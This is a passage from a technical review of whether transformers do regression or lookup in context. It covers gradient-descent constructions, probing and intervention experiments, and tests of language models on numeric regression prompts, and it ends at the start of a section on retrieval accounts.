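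The next step needs the remaining errors, which are now 1 and 2. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* tracks them by updating the labels instead of a weight vector. Each layer subtracts the latest correction from every example's label. The query's entry starts at zero and is updated in the same way, so it ends up as the negative of the prediction. The table shows that entry with the sign corrected.

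| After layer | Entry for input 1 | Entry for input 2 | Prediction for query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

By the second layer the prediction is larger than either label. A step size of 0.2 would have given the exact answer in one layer. The right step size is one divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which changes from prompt to prompt, but the layer's step size is fixed. In more dimensions the same problem involves the matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1}$.

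This limits what one layer can do. For noise-free Gaussian prompts, the best single linear-attention layer has a normalised error of $(d+1)/(k+d+1)$, or 0.34 with $k=40$ examples in $d=20$ dimensions. Twelve steps of gradient descent with a fixed step size would leave an error of very roughly 0.01. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer network has an error of 0.0006, so if each of its layers performs one gradient step, those steps must be more effective than fixed-size ones.

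Stacked softmax heads can also go beyond averaging. On the same prompt, a head that scores two positions by the product of their inputs returns 3.46 and 3.76 for the two examples and 3.91 for the query. The errors on the examples are −1.46 and 0.24. A second head that smooths these errors in the same way adds 0.16 to the query's prediction, raising it to 4.06, above the largest label. With further rounds, the prediction approaches 4.96. It stays short of 6 because this procedure fits a curve built from the smoother's weights, not a straight line. Still, every operation in the sequence is a lookup, and the result is higher than any weighted average of 2 and 4 could be.

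### Constructions: what suitable weights could do

One kind of evidence is a proof that some set of weights implements a given algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues build two regression algorithms from four operations, each of which a single transformer layer can carry out. The operations are copying numbers from one position to another, multiplying matrices, dividing by a number, and taking linear combinations.

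Their first algorithm is gradient descent on one example at a time. The second computes ridge regression exactly, which normally requires inverting the matrix $X^\top X + \lambda I$. To avoid that, they use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse for each new example. If $B$ is the current inverse and $x$ is the new input, the updated inverse is

$$B' = B - \frac{(Bx)(Bx)^\top}{1 + x^\top B x}$$

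The formula requires division only by a number. In one dimension with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts at 1. Adding an example with input 2 changes it to $1 - 4/5 = 1/5$, which matches the direct calculation, $1/(1 + 4)$.

These proofs show that some setting of the weights works, but Akyürek and colleagues say that a network need not learn it. Trained networks can't be following the gradient-descent construction literally. It uses nine operations for each example, so a 40-example prompt would need several hundred layers if each operation took one layer. The networks that Akyürek and colleagues trained matched least squares with eight or more layers. They also needed smaller vectors than the ridge construction, in which the size of each position's vector grows with the square of the input dimension. Networks with vectors of 16 and 32 numbers came close to ridge regression in 8 and 16 dimensions.

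Depth affected which method the trained networks most resembled. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close, and networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. One would expect roughly this pattern if more layers meant more steps of gradient descent, because stopping gradient descent early keeps the fitted weights small, much as a ridge penalty does. But one would also expect it from any other method that becomes more accurate with depth.

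Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, give a more efficient construction. A transformer with $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on all the examples at once, with an error that grows only in proportion to $L$. The construction covers least squares, ridge regression, Lasso and logistic regression. Its attention layers replace softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. The resulting weights are non-negative but needn't sum to one, so the heads aren't restricted to taking averages.

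They also construct transformers that choose between algorithms. In one design, the network holds out part of the prompt, runs ridge regression with several penalties on the rest, and picks the penalty that best predicts the held-out part. A transformer they trained on prompts with two noise levels came close to the lowest possible error on both, and beat ridge regression with any single penalty.

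That result fits the design, but it also fits another procedure. When there are two possible noise levels, the Bayes-optimal predictor runs both ridge regressions and averages their answers, weighted by the probability of each noise level, without holding out any data. The error curves alone don't show which procedure, if either, the network uses.

Constructions also exist for curves. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, use the early attention layers to compute features of each input, such as $x^2$, $x^3$ and higher powers. A final linear-attention layer then does regression on those features. If $v(x)$ is the list of features, the network's prediction is

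$$\hat y = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, v(x_i)^\top\right) \Sigma^{-1}\, v(x_{\text{query}}), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[v(x)v(x)^\top\right]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the distribution of the inputs rather than the inputs in this prompt, so the network can store its inverse in the weights. With many examples the difference hardly matters, and the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$ when the features can represent the function exactly.

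This is regression, but it depends on the covariance of the training inputs. Suppose the only feature is $x$ and a new prompt doubles every input. The average squared input is then four times its training value, but the stored matrix doesn't change, so the fitted slope is four times too large. For the 20-dimensional Gaussian prompts in the earlier sections, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the formula becomes the shortcut baseline, which is far less accurate than least squares.

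Hsu and colleagues also trained networks on random fourth-degree polynomials. A network designed from their theory and a standard softmax transformer had comparable errors, while a network with only linear attention improved more slowly as prompts got longer. They compared only errors, so the results don't show whether the trained networks compute powers of the input as the construction in their theory does.

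There are constructions for lookup as well. Earlier sections described proofs that softmax attention can represent a kernel smoother and that training can find nearest-neighbour copying. Since the same type of network can implement either kind of algorithm, the answer depends on the weights that training produces.

### Comparing trained weights with the constructions

Von Oswald and colleagues made this comparison for a single layer of linear attention trained on regression prompts. The trained weights matched the weights they had constructed to perform one gradient step. The layer's predictions also matched those of the gradient step, as did their sensitivity to each entry of the query. The cosine similarity between the sensitivities was essentially 1, so the layer and the gradient step were the same linear rule up to scale. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with some damping, also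 reproduced the error curve of repeated gradient steps.

This is much stronger evidence than a similar error curve, but it comes from a network that can compute few other things. Whatever its weights, one linear-attention layer that reads out labels returns a sum of the form $\sum_i (x_{\text{query}}^\top W x_i)\, y_i$, and for Gaussian inputs the best choice of $W$ is a multiple of the identity. Ahn and colleagues later proved more generally that such a layer reaches its lowest training error when it performs one step of a modified gradient descent. Resemblance to gradient descent alone doesn't mean much, since one can rewrite any linear-attention layer as some kind of gradient update. The result is informative because the layer matches a specific step on a specific error.

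The main criticism is that the gradient-descent reading has little support outside such simplified networks, and the experiments with larger ones do weaken it. Networks with several linear-attention layers beat plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant, which they call GD++, described these networks well. GD++ also adjusts the inputs at each step:

$$x_j \leftarrow \left(I - \gamma X^\top X\right) x_j$$

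The adjustment shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, which makes the remaining problem easier for a fixed step size. With $\gamma$ tuned, the sensitivities of GD++ and the network again matched almost perfectly. This fit is still some evidence, even though the researchers arrived at GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit and it has an extra number to adjust, because one tuned number gives little freedom to match a network's sensitivities on every prompt. The agreement was only approximate for networks with softmax attention, or with the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers place between attention layers. Those networks are the closest to the ones that produced the error curves.

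Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, holds that it is still unclear whether training actually produces the gradient-descent algorithms that researchers have constructed. Hagiwara tested an alternative, that a small network learns the exact least-squares formula. With one input variable and an intercept, the formula is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\left(x_{\text{query}} - \bar x\right)$$

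Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is the covariance of inputs and labels. The hard step for a network is dividing by $V$, which differs between prompts.

Hagiwara's construction uses two layers of linear attention. The first subtracts the averages, and the second computes $C$ and $V$. The division by $V$ comes from layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. Suppose a position holds 4, 0.06, −0.06 and −4, where 4 is $V$ and 0.06 is proportional to $C$. The standard deviation is about 2.83, almost entirely because of the two large entries. Rescaling turns 0.06 into 0.021, which is $0.06/4$ times a constant, so the network divides by $V$ without a separate division operation.

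To see whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara trained ten networks with the same design, each on prompts of 50 examples. If a network divides in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should correlate with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation was above 0.9 in two of the ten networks. The most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, so at least one other solution works as well or better.

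The follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, adds a mask that keeps the query out of the averages. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs, and this time one of them was the most accurate run, with a squared error of 0.000058. Hagiwara fitted that network's outputs as a combination of ten candidate terms. The three terms of the least-squares formula had coefficients within 0.003 of their correct values, and the other coefficients were close to zero. The network's internal arrangement still differed from the construction, because separate parts produced unneeded terms that cancelled in the final sum.

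These networks also show that similar behaviour can be weak evidence of a shared algorithm. One step of gradient descent, with the best fixed step size, had an error of 0.043 on the same task. Most of that error comes from not dividing by the variance of the inputs, which typically differs from its average by about 20% for 50 random inputs. Four steps had an error of 0.000061, nearly the same as the trained network's, so judging by error alone, the network could be running four gradient steps. The evidence that it isn't comes from its internals, specifically its two layers and the correlation with $1/V$. Hagiwara suggests that the network learns the exact formula because it is small, and that gradient descent may appear in larger ones.

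The training conditions were also unusually favourable. The network was trained to match the least-squares prediction instead of a noisy label, and a penalty on some of the weights pushed unneeded ones towards zero. So the experiments show that training can produce an exact regression formula in a very small network, but it did so in only a minority of runs, even under these conditions.

Whether a network uses gradient descent, GD++ or an exact formula matters less for the question of lookup than for understanding transformers. All three fit a rule to the prompt's examples, and all three can give labels negative weights, depending on the query. The criticism is relevant to lookup only because researchers have not identified any algorithm in ordinary softmax networks, so those networks may be doing something else.

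### Reading the weight vector from the activations

Ordinary networks are harder to analyze directly, so researchers often use probes. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity.

Akyürek and colleagues froze a network trained on 4-dimensional regression and looked for two quantities inside it. One was the moment vector $X^\top y$, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need. The other was the least-squares weight vector. They trained separate probes for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe first learned which positions to read from, then passed the result through either a linear function or a small neural network.

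The probes recovered both quantities accurately from deep layers and poorly from the input layer. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the same order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. Small neural networks used as probes did better than linear probes, so the network being studied does not store the two quantities in the simple form that the constructions use. Probes were significantly worse at recovering the moment vector from the control network, whose prompts all had the same weight vector.

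The location of the information also suggests that the network fits a rule before the query arrives. The probes read mainly from the position of the latest label or, once there were more than four examples, evenly from the labels after the fourth. In this kind of transformer, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so these activations can't depend on a later query. Kernel smoothing can't compute its weights until the query arrives, because they measure similarity to it. A weight vector computed before then is a fitted rule that the network can apply to any query.

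The probes alone can't establish that the network runs a regression algorithm. A least-squares weight vector is a function of the examples, so a sufficiently flexible probe could compute it from inputs and labels that the network had merely gathered in one place. The probes' poor results on the input layer count against this only partly, since gathering the examples also takes several layers. Even if the network does compute the weight vector, it might not use it to make its predictions.

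Probing for these quantities also doesn't separate regression from stored-task averaging. Averaging also starts from $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X$ and ends with a weight vector $\hat w$, as shown by the formula in the section on stored tasks. On noise-free prompts with enough examples, any accurate method must end up close to the true weight vector. The two methods differ in the step from the moments to the weight vector, which is a regression in one and a softmax over stored tasks in the other.

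### Changing the activations and watching the predictions

A more direct test is to change an internal quantity and see whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm requires. Gibson and colleagues did this in their 2-layer networks trained on Markov chains and found separate circuits for memorising and generalising. They traced each circuit by replacing the signals between components, one at a time, with their average values and measuring how much the predictions changed.

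The generalising circuit is an induction head, the component described in the first section. Its first attention layer records, at each position, which symbol came before. Its second layer uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and average the symbols that followed them. If the sequence is A B C A B A, both earlier A's are followed by B, so the network predicts B. The best general method for this task is a lookup in the prompt, so a network that generalises to unseen chains may be doing nothing more than that.

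The memorising circuit instead encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, averages the codes over the whole sequence into one vector, and uses that vector to select a stored set of transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network while it processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This is causal evidence for task lookup, which a probe could not have provided. Further analysis indicated that the vector represents how probable each stored chain is, rather than the pair frequencies themselves.

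A comparable experiment in a regression network would change the encoded weight vector. Suppose the prompt implies $w = (2,-1)$, and a researcher edits the activations so that they encode $(2,0)$. If the network multiplies this vector by the query, its prediction should rise from 5 to 6 for the query $(3,1)$ and from −2 to 2 for $(1,4)$. In general, the change in the prediction should equal the edit multiplied by the query. We would not expect this pattern from a network that averages labels after seeing the query.

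That experiment would rule out prompt lookup as the whole mechanism, but not stored-task averaging, which may also finish by multiplying an estimated weight vector by the query. To separate those two, the edit has to come earlier, at the moment vector. Take again the one-dimensional prompt with input 1 and label 2.2, where the stored slopes are 1 and 3 and the noise variance is 0.25. The moment is 2.2. If an edit doubles it to 4.4, the two methods respond differently:

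| Encoded moment | Slope from ridge regression | Slope from stored-task averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.76 | 2.66 |
| 4.4 | 3.52 | 3.00 |
| 8.8 | 7.04 | 3.00 |

As long as the inputs stay the same, ridge regression responds in proportion to the edit, while an average of stored tasks can't go beyond the largest stored slope. With a large and varied pool of tasks, the two responses would be closer for ordinary values, so the edit should aim for a weight vector well outside the pool.

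Akyürek and colleagues report no intervention of either kind in their main text. Hagiwara came somewhat closer by setting nearly all of one network's output weights to zero, and found that a single internal value almost reproduced the least-squares line. This intervention shows which value the output depends on, but it doesn't change the encoded slope. Gibson and colleagues ran the right kind of experiment, but on a memorising circuit for Markov chains, where the result supports lookup.

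Akyürek and colleagues' probes suggest where to make the edits, near layer 7 for the moment vector and layer 12 for the weight vector. Because the network encodes both vectors nonlinearly, a researcher couldn't edit them by adding a fixed direction to the activations. Copying whole activations from another prompt, as Gibson and colleagues did, avoids that problem, but it may also carry over the other prompt's inputs and labels. A shift in the predictions could then come from a new lookup over the copied examples, so the experiment would need a control for that.

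## Do language models trained on text beat nearest neighbours at regression?

The networks in the earlier sections were trained only on regression prompts. Researchers test whether a language model can also fit a rule by typing out the examples, leaving the last label blank and asking the model to fill it in.

In most of these tests, the model outputs only a number, so the calculation has to happen inside the network. A model that writes out its working can follow a textbook method step by step, and a model that can run code can call a least-squares routine. Success would then show that the model knows a regression method and can carry it out, which is a different ability from fitting the examples as it reads them.

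### Functions drawn from a Gaussian process

The most controlled of these tests is in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. The researchers used Qwen-3 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew their functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. They chose two kernels, where $\delta$ is the distance between the inputs:

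$$k_{\text{rough}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-\delta/\ell}, \qquad k_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-\delta^2/2\ell}$$

The rough kernel (Matérn ½) produces jagged functions, and the smooth one (squared exponential) produces gentle curves. The length scale $\ell$, either 1 or 8, sets how quickly correlation fades with distance. The researchers drew 200 functions for each setting, with one to four input variables, and added noise to the labels. Each prompt listed 0 to 49 examples, with inputs drawn at random between 0 and 29, and instructed the model to give its best estimate of the next output "and only that".

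They compared the average absolute error with two references. They treated the error of Gaussian-process regression on the same examples as a practical lower bound, and the expected error of copying the nearest example's label as an upper bound for a model that only repeats what it has seen.

The Qwen-3 models' errors generally approached those of the Gaussian-process reference as the prompts got longer, and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour reference. The two larger models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than the smallest. The researchers conclude that the models are not "simply recalling information from earlier in their context window".

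The result doesn't hold for every language model. Of the three Llama models tested, only the one with 70 billion parameters beat the nearest-neighbour reference, and only occasionally. The smallest Llama's errors were far larger than the outputs themselves. Google's Gemma models did better, but the Mistral models did very poorly, the larger one worse than the smaller. Further training on functions from the smooth kernel brought even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's error closer to the Gaussian-process reference at every prompt length.

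### The best predictor is itself a kernel method

Gaussian-process regression predicts with

$$\hat y = k_*^\top \left(K + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} y$$

Here $k_*$ lists the kernel values between the query and each example, $K$ holds those between the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is the dual form of ridge regression with a kernel in place of the inner product. The best possible predictor in this experiment is therefore kernel regression. Finding that a model approaches its error can't refute the claim that language models do kernel regression, but it does count against the claim that they copy a single label.

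This result may also count against the view that models average several labels, depending on the weights the best predictor uses. The table gives these weights for prompts with two examples, labelled 1 and 1.5.

| Kernel | Noise | Example inputs | Query | Weights on the two labels | Best prediction | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough, $\ell = 1$ | none | 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.59 and 0.14 | 0.80 | 1 |
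| Rough, $\ell = 8$ | none | 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Smooth, $\ell = 8$ | none | 0 and 1 | 2 | −0.88 and 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| Smooth, $\ell = 8$ | as large as the signal | 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.22 and 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.5 |

For the rough kernel in one dimension without noise, the best prediction uses only the nearest example on each side, because examples further out add no information once those two outputs are known. Both weights are positive, and when they add up to less than one, the prediction is pulled towards zero, the average output of these functions. Noise brings more distant examples into the average, but with this kernel it never makes a weight negative. So on the rough functions, a model could match the ideal method by looking up nearby labels, averaging them and shrinking the result towards zero, which is prompt lookup in almost the narrow sense.

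The smooth kernel is more demanding. In the third row, the labels rise from 1 to 1.5 and the prediction continues the trend to 1.77, which no average of the labels could reach. But in the last row, noise as large as the signal removes the effect, and the researchers state a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. A strong test would need smooth functions, little noise and queries beyond the range of the examples.

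The stated variances also make copying the nearest example's label a very weak baseline. A copied label includes its own noise, so the error variance is at least 0.002 even when the nearest example is right next to the query. Always answering zero gives a variance of exactly 0.002, so a model could beat the nearest-neighbour reference while ignoring the examples. The absolute error is 0.036 for answering zero and between 0.036 and 0.050 for copying. Perfect knowledge of the function would still leave an error of 0.025.

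These may not have been the settings used. The printed formula for the nearest-neighbour reference averages the variance of the error, but the derivation calls for its square root. With the stated variances, the formula would put the reference below 0.004, which no method could beat because the noise alone adds 0.025 to the error. Elsewhere the researchers use Gaussian processes with a variance of 1. If the test functions had that variance too, copying would be a fairer comparison. With 49 examples and the rough kernel at length scale 1, its error would be about 0.5, against a little over 0.4 for the best predictor. On the smoothest functions both errors would be smaller but the ratio between them larger, with copying at about 0.1 and the best predictor not far above the 0.025 from noise, so the smooth functions give the clearer comparison.

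The researchers find it especially impressive that the models predict well with four input variables. If each variable ranges from 0 to 29, though, 49 examples are very sparse, and the nearest one to a typical query is nearly 7 units away. At that distance the smooth kernel, as printed, gives a correlation of about 0.06 even at the longer length scale, so the best prediction is close to zero and nothing in the prompt helps much. (The usual definition of this kernel squares $\ell$. That would make the correlation about 0.7, and the test would be informative.)

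### Beating the lower bound

On functions with the short length scale, the Qwen-3 models had lower errors than the Gaussian-process reference after a few examples. If the reference were the Bayes-optimal predictor, no method could beat it on average. The researchers call it an "empirical" bound and say they trained the regression on the same examples the model saw. A Gaussian process that has to estimate its own settings from three or four noisy points will often get them wrong, and a model whose guesses stay close to the average can then do better. Chance may also play a part, since an average over 200 functions has a sampling error of about 5%.

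The reference error isn't the lowest achievable on short prompts, so a model that comes close to it may still be noticeably worse than optimal.

### Which kernel fits the predictions?

The researchers also tried to work out what assumptions about functions are implicit in the models' predictions. For each prompt, they scored the model's answer by its probability under a Gaussian process with a given kernel. On functions of one variable, the answers scored highest under the roughest kernel and lowest under the smoothest, even when the functions were smooth.

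They then checked the method on a case with a known answer by replacing the language model with Gaussian processes. Predictions made with the smooth kernel, on smooth functions, also scored higher under the rough kernel, so the method can't be trusted to recover even the kernel that produced the predictions. They explain that rough kernels allow a wider range of outputs and so penalise a miss less. For example, if two kernels both predict 0, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 1, an answer of 0.5 is five standard deviations out under the first and only half of one under the second.

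A mismatch in settings probably contributes, since the scoring kernels had a variance of 1, a thousand times the variance stated for the functions. A Gaussian process's best guess lies at the peak of its own distribution, so a correctly specified smooth kernel should give its own predictions good scores.

As a correction, the researchers fitted an extra variance shared by all the kernels. In some cases the models' predictions then scored higher under smoother kernels, so the apparent preference for rough functions was at least partly an artefact. A preference for short length scales remained after the correction. A method with a short length scale relies mostly on examples close to the query, so this result, if anything, makes the models look more like local lookup.

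### Straight lines are a harder test for lookup

Linear functions make it easier to tell averaging from regression, because the right answer often lies outside the range of the labels. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models prompts with 50 examples each. They compared the models with standard regression programs at their default settings, on 100 random prompts per dataset. The prompts named the inputs "Feature 0", "Feature 1" and so on, and told the model to output only its estimate.

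In one dataset, only one of the three input variables affected the output. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had an average absolute error of 0.14, against 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting and 5.32 for random forests. (The last two are widely used methods that combine many decision trees.) Linear regression wasn't exact because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals. The rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, and the weights averaged 50, which gives an error of about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore almost as accurate as the rounded inputs allowed.

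No average of the labels could have achieved an error of 0.14. In 2 prompts out of 51, the query lies beyond every example on the variable that matters, by about 0.4 on average. A method whose answer stays between the smallest and largest labels then misses by about 20, which alone adds nearly 0.8 to its average error. This estimate is rough because a hundred prompts contain only about four such queries, but 0.14 is well below it. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-4, whose error was above 0.8, although GPT-4 did beat the nearest-neighbour programs.

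Vacareanu and colleagues also compared the language models with 70 versions of nearest-neighbour prediction, varying the number of neighbours, the weighting and the measure of distance. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset in that comparison. Language models took the top nine places on all but one dataset. The researchers picked the best of the 70 for each dataset after seeing the results, which favours nearest neighbours. The best of 70 is a much better baseline than copying one label, though none of the 70 learns which variables to ignore.

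The language models did poorly when the functions came from neural networks with random weights, and at least one ordinary nearest-neighbour method beat Claude 3 Opus. Garg and colleagues' transformer did as well on functions of this type as a network fitted to each prompt, but it had trained on millions of such functions. The language models did best on lines, polynomials and waves, which are common in textbooks and code.

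### Ones and zeros

Bhattamishra and colleagues ran an earlier test on strings of bits, which avoid the problem of how a model reads decimals. They froze the weights of the original GPT-2, which had been trained on text, and trained only a small input network, which turned each bit string into a vector, and a small output network. On conjunctions, the frozen model did somewhat better than nearest neighbours but fell well short of the near-perfect accuracy of a transformer trained in full on the task.

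They then gave the frozen GPT-2 the task that rewards lookup, where each label after the first 20 matches that of the nearest earlier input. It was almost perfect. Some of its attention heads attended to the label of the nearest earlier input, much like induction heads that match by similarity. A network of the same size with random frozen weights scored barely above chance, so the trained input and output layers can't explain the result on their own. Training on text gave GPT-2 components that work as a nearest-neighbour lookup.

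In a second test, the researchers gave bit strings to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and instructed them to act as a learning algorithm. On conjunctions and majority functions, all three matched or beat nearest neighbours for inputs of up to 7 bits. GPT-4 still slightly beat nearest neighbours at 15 bits.

The researchers point out that there are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions on 7 bits, far too many for a model to have stored. But the tests used only a few families of these, and there are just 2,187 conjunctions on 7 bits, because each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter. So a model might still be recognising the type of rule and narrowing down the options. Short strings also make lookup easy. With 50 evenly spread examples, about 96% of queries differ from some example in at most one bit, so matching nearest neighbours at this size is weak evidence that a model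 does more than look things up.

### What the names of the variables add

Variables in real datasets have names, such as "mileage", that a language model can use. Nafar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B on three datasets: used car prices, US insurance costs, and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes. The prompts used one to three variables and 10, 30 or 100 examples. One version gave the real names, another replaced them with "Feature 1" and "Output", and a third kept the names but replaced the output values with random numbers. The models were also tested without examples, given only the average and spread of the outputs.

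Random labels gave the worst results, and adding more of them made the results worse. If the models had used the examples only to recognise the subject and then answered from memory, the labels would have mattered less. A method that averages nearby labels would also do worse with random labels, so this control is evidence against pure recall but not against lookup in the prompt.

With real labels, prompts that named the variables generally did better than prompts that didn't. The gap was large with 10 examples and had closed by 100. With 10 or 30 examples, models given the names usually beat ridge regression and random forests. Replacing a name with an unrelated one that had the same range of values, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status", gave the same results as leaving the names out. Nafar and colleagues propose a spectrum between learning and retrieval, where more examples move a model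 towards learning and more named variables mostly move it towards retrieval.

In a side experiment, the researchers sorted the examples by label. Accuracy dropped, and the predictions went up for ascending lists and down for descending ones. Least squares, ridge regression and nearest neighbours don't explain this effect, because they give the same answer in any order. The models seem to have been partly continuing the sequence.

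Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, repeated the comparison with much newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used 20 real datasets from nine scientific fields. They switched off tools for every model and extended reasoning for all but GPT-5.2, which ran at its low reasoning setting. The table gives the median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

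| Examples in the prompt | Language models, with names | Three best standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | not applicable |
| 5 | 0.346 | −0.081 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.846 |

With five examples, the language models beat the standard methods on 19 of the 20 datasets. Nearly all of that advantage came from the names, which added 0.343 to the median $R^2$ at five examples but only 0.04 at 100. Without names, the language models did about as well as the standard methods with five or ten examples. From 25 examples on, still without names, they fell behind TabPFN, a transformer trained for regression on synthetic tables, much as Garg and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic lines.

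The names helped little unless they matched the columns. When Ma and colleagues attached the right names to the wrong columns, the gain fell from 0.343 to 0.046, and names from another field made the predictions slightly worse than no names. The models were using knowledge of what each variable does, and knowing the general subject helped little.

The same group then built 25 tasks from physical formulas, in which two inputs had the same value in every example. For instance, if the inputs are force and area and they are always equal, the pressure is always 1, and the examples can't show which input raises it. Someone who knows what the names mean will predict 2 when the force is 2 and the area is 1. The models' predictions also matched the meanings of the names, and swapping the two names reversed the predicted relation. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions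 moved gradually towards the examples. In four of the five models, the shift was consistent with Bayesian updating, with the knowledge behind the names as the prior.

Bayes' rule more exactly describes the spectrum between looking up an answer and learning from nothing. Every prediction combines the prior with the examples, and the examples get more weight as they accumulate. A model that predicts this way falls between the two extremes, and it resembles ridge regression, whose penalty also encodes an expectation about the task.

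Naming the type of function has a similar effect. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the prompt gave two points and said that the function was Gaussian (a bell curve). For inputs far beyond the points, the model predicted values close to zero, as expected for a bell curve. Two points can't fix a bell curve's centre, height and width, so the shape came from what the model had learned about the word "Gaussian".

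### Could the models have seen the numbers before?

Language models train on so much text that it may include the test data, a problem known as contamination. To guard against this, Vacareanu and colleagues generated new random data for every prompt and wrote new formulas that were unlikely to be online. They also named a well-known benchmark formula in some prompts and found that this made no significant difference to the models' error. They tested Falcon 40B, whose training data is public, and it also managed some regression, though less well than the newer models.

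Nafar and colleagues think these precautions are not enough. In their experiments without names, extra variables helped the language models more than they helped ridge regression and random forests, and the gains didn't match each variable's importance. The effect did not appear in the Indian admissions data, which they consider the least likely to be in the training text. They conjecture that models can recognise a dataset from its numbers alone. They also object that some of the new formulas resemble common expressions.

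The evidence suggests that models recognise the datasets, but other explanations also fit it. A column of values between 2005 and 2019 looks like a column of years even without a name, so a model could guess the subject without having seen the dataset. Ma and colleagues found that changing the scale of the values cut the benefit of names from 0.343 to 0.234, so the models do respond to magnitudes. Nafar and colleagues acknowledge that contamination is hard to tell apart from background knowledge here.

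Their objection to the formulas is weaker. Their example is a line with two waves added, which they say is approximately the line. In Vacareanu and colleagues' version, the output climbs by 100 over the full range and each wave moves it up or down by up to 10. A straight line misses much of that, and language models took eight of the top ten places on this dataset. The objection is stronger when applied to types of function, because a model that has read thousands of examples of "output equals a constant times one column" has an advantage on such a prompt. But each prompt used a new random constant, so the model still had to get the constant from the examples and could not have got it from a stored copy of the data.

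Ma and colleagues test more directly whether the models had memorised the datasets. Six of their 20 datasets came out after the training cutoffs of all five models, and the language models remained comparable to the standard methods on those six. Recall of the datasets is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though the models could still use general knowledge of the subject, which the names are meant to prompt.

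Nafar and colleagues recommend testing on functions that no common formula approximates. The random functions in the Qwen-3 experiments meet that standard, because a draw from a Gaussian process has no formula, but averaging nearby labels works well on them. Averaging fails on the linear prompts, but the form of their rule is familiar. A test could avoid both weaknesses by using smooth random functions with little noise and placing the queries outside the range of the examples.

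### When the model writes out its working

Before Vacareanu and colleagues told the models to output only a number, Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained its answers, but the explanations often didn't match the answers. For a one-variable linear prompt, it correctly divided outputs by inputs, found a constant of about 39.8 and multiplied the new input by it. On a harder formula, it answered 436.60 when the true value was 434.54, but the linear equation it wrote out can't have produced that answer, because its terms add up to several thousand.

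Writing out a method could also make the answer worse. On the line with waves, Claude 3 Opus fitted a straight line in its explanation and predicted 40.69, when the truth was 30.86. Asked for the number alone, it answered 30.91. On a linear prompt with two variables, it wrote out a nearest-neighbour calculation that averaged one label each from examples 50 and 54, although the prompt contained only 50 examples. So the method a model writes out, whether regression or lookup, is poor evidence of how it produces an answer without an explanation.

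Newer models rely more on written reasoning steps, which can in principle improve a regression by adding computation beyond a single pass through the network. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that first estimates the weight vector from the prompt and then refines the estimate in repeated steps. How many steps help depends on how diverse the training tasks were, and the number of examples limits how far the error can fall.

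Reasoning before answering has had little measured effect on real data so far. Nafar and colleagues found that when the prompt had no examples, predictions were about as accurate with reasoning as without it. Ma and colleagues found no substantial improvement from extended reasoning with five examples. Neither result covers a long prompt with a clean linear rule, where writing out the least-squares calculation should help most. Running code would give the exact answer in that case, whatever the network can do by itself.

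## Does the synthetic result refute retrieval accounts of language models?

Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on linear prompts counts against the idea that a language model can only average the labels in its prompt. The best-known sceptics argue instead that a language model draws on a store built up in training. Garg and colleagues' experiments involve no text and no language model, so their result can directly refute only a claim about transformers in general.

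### What the sceptics claim

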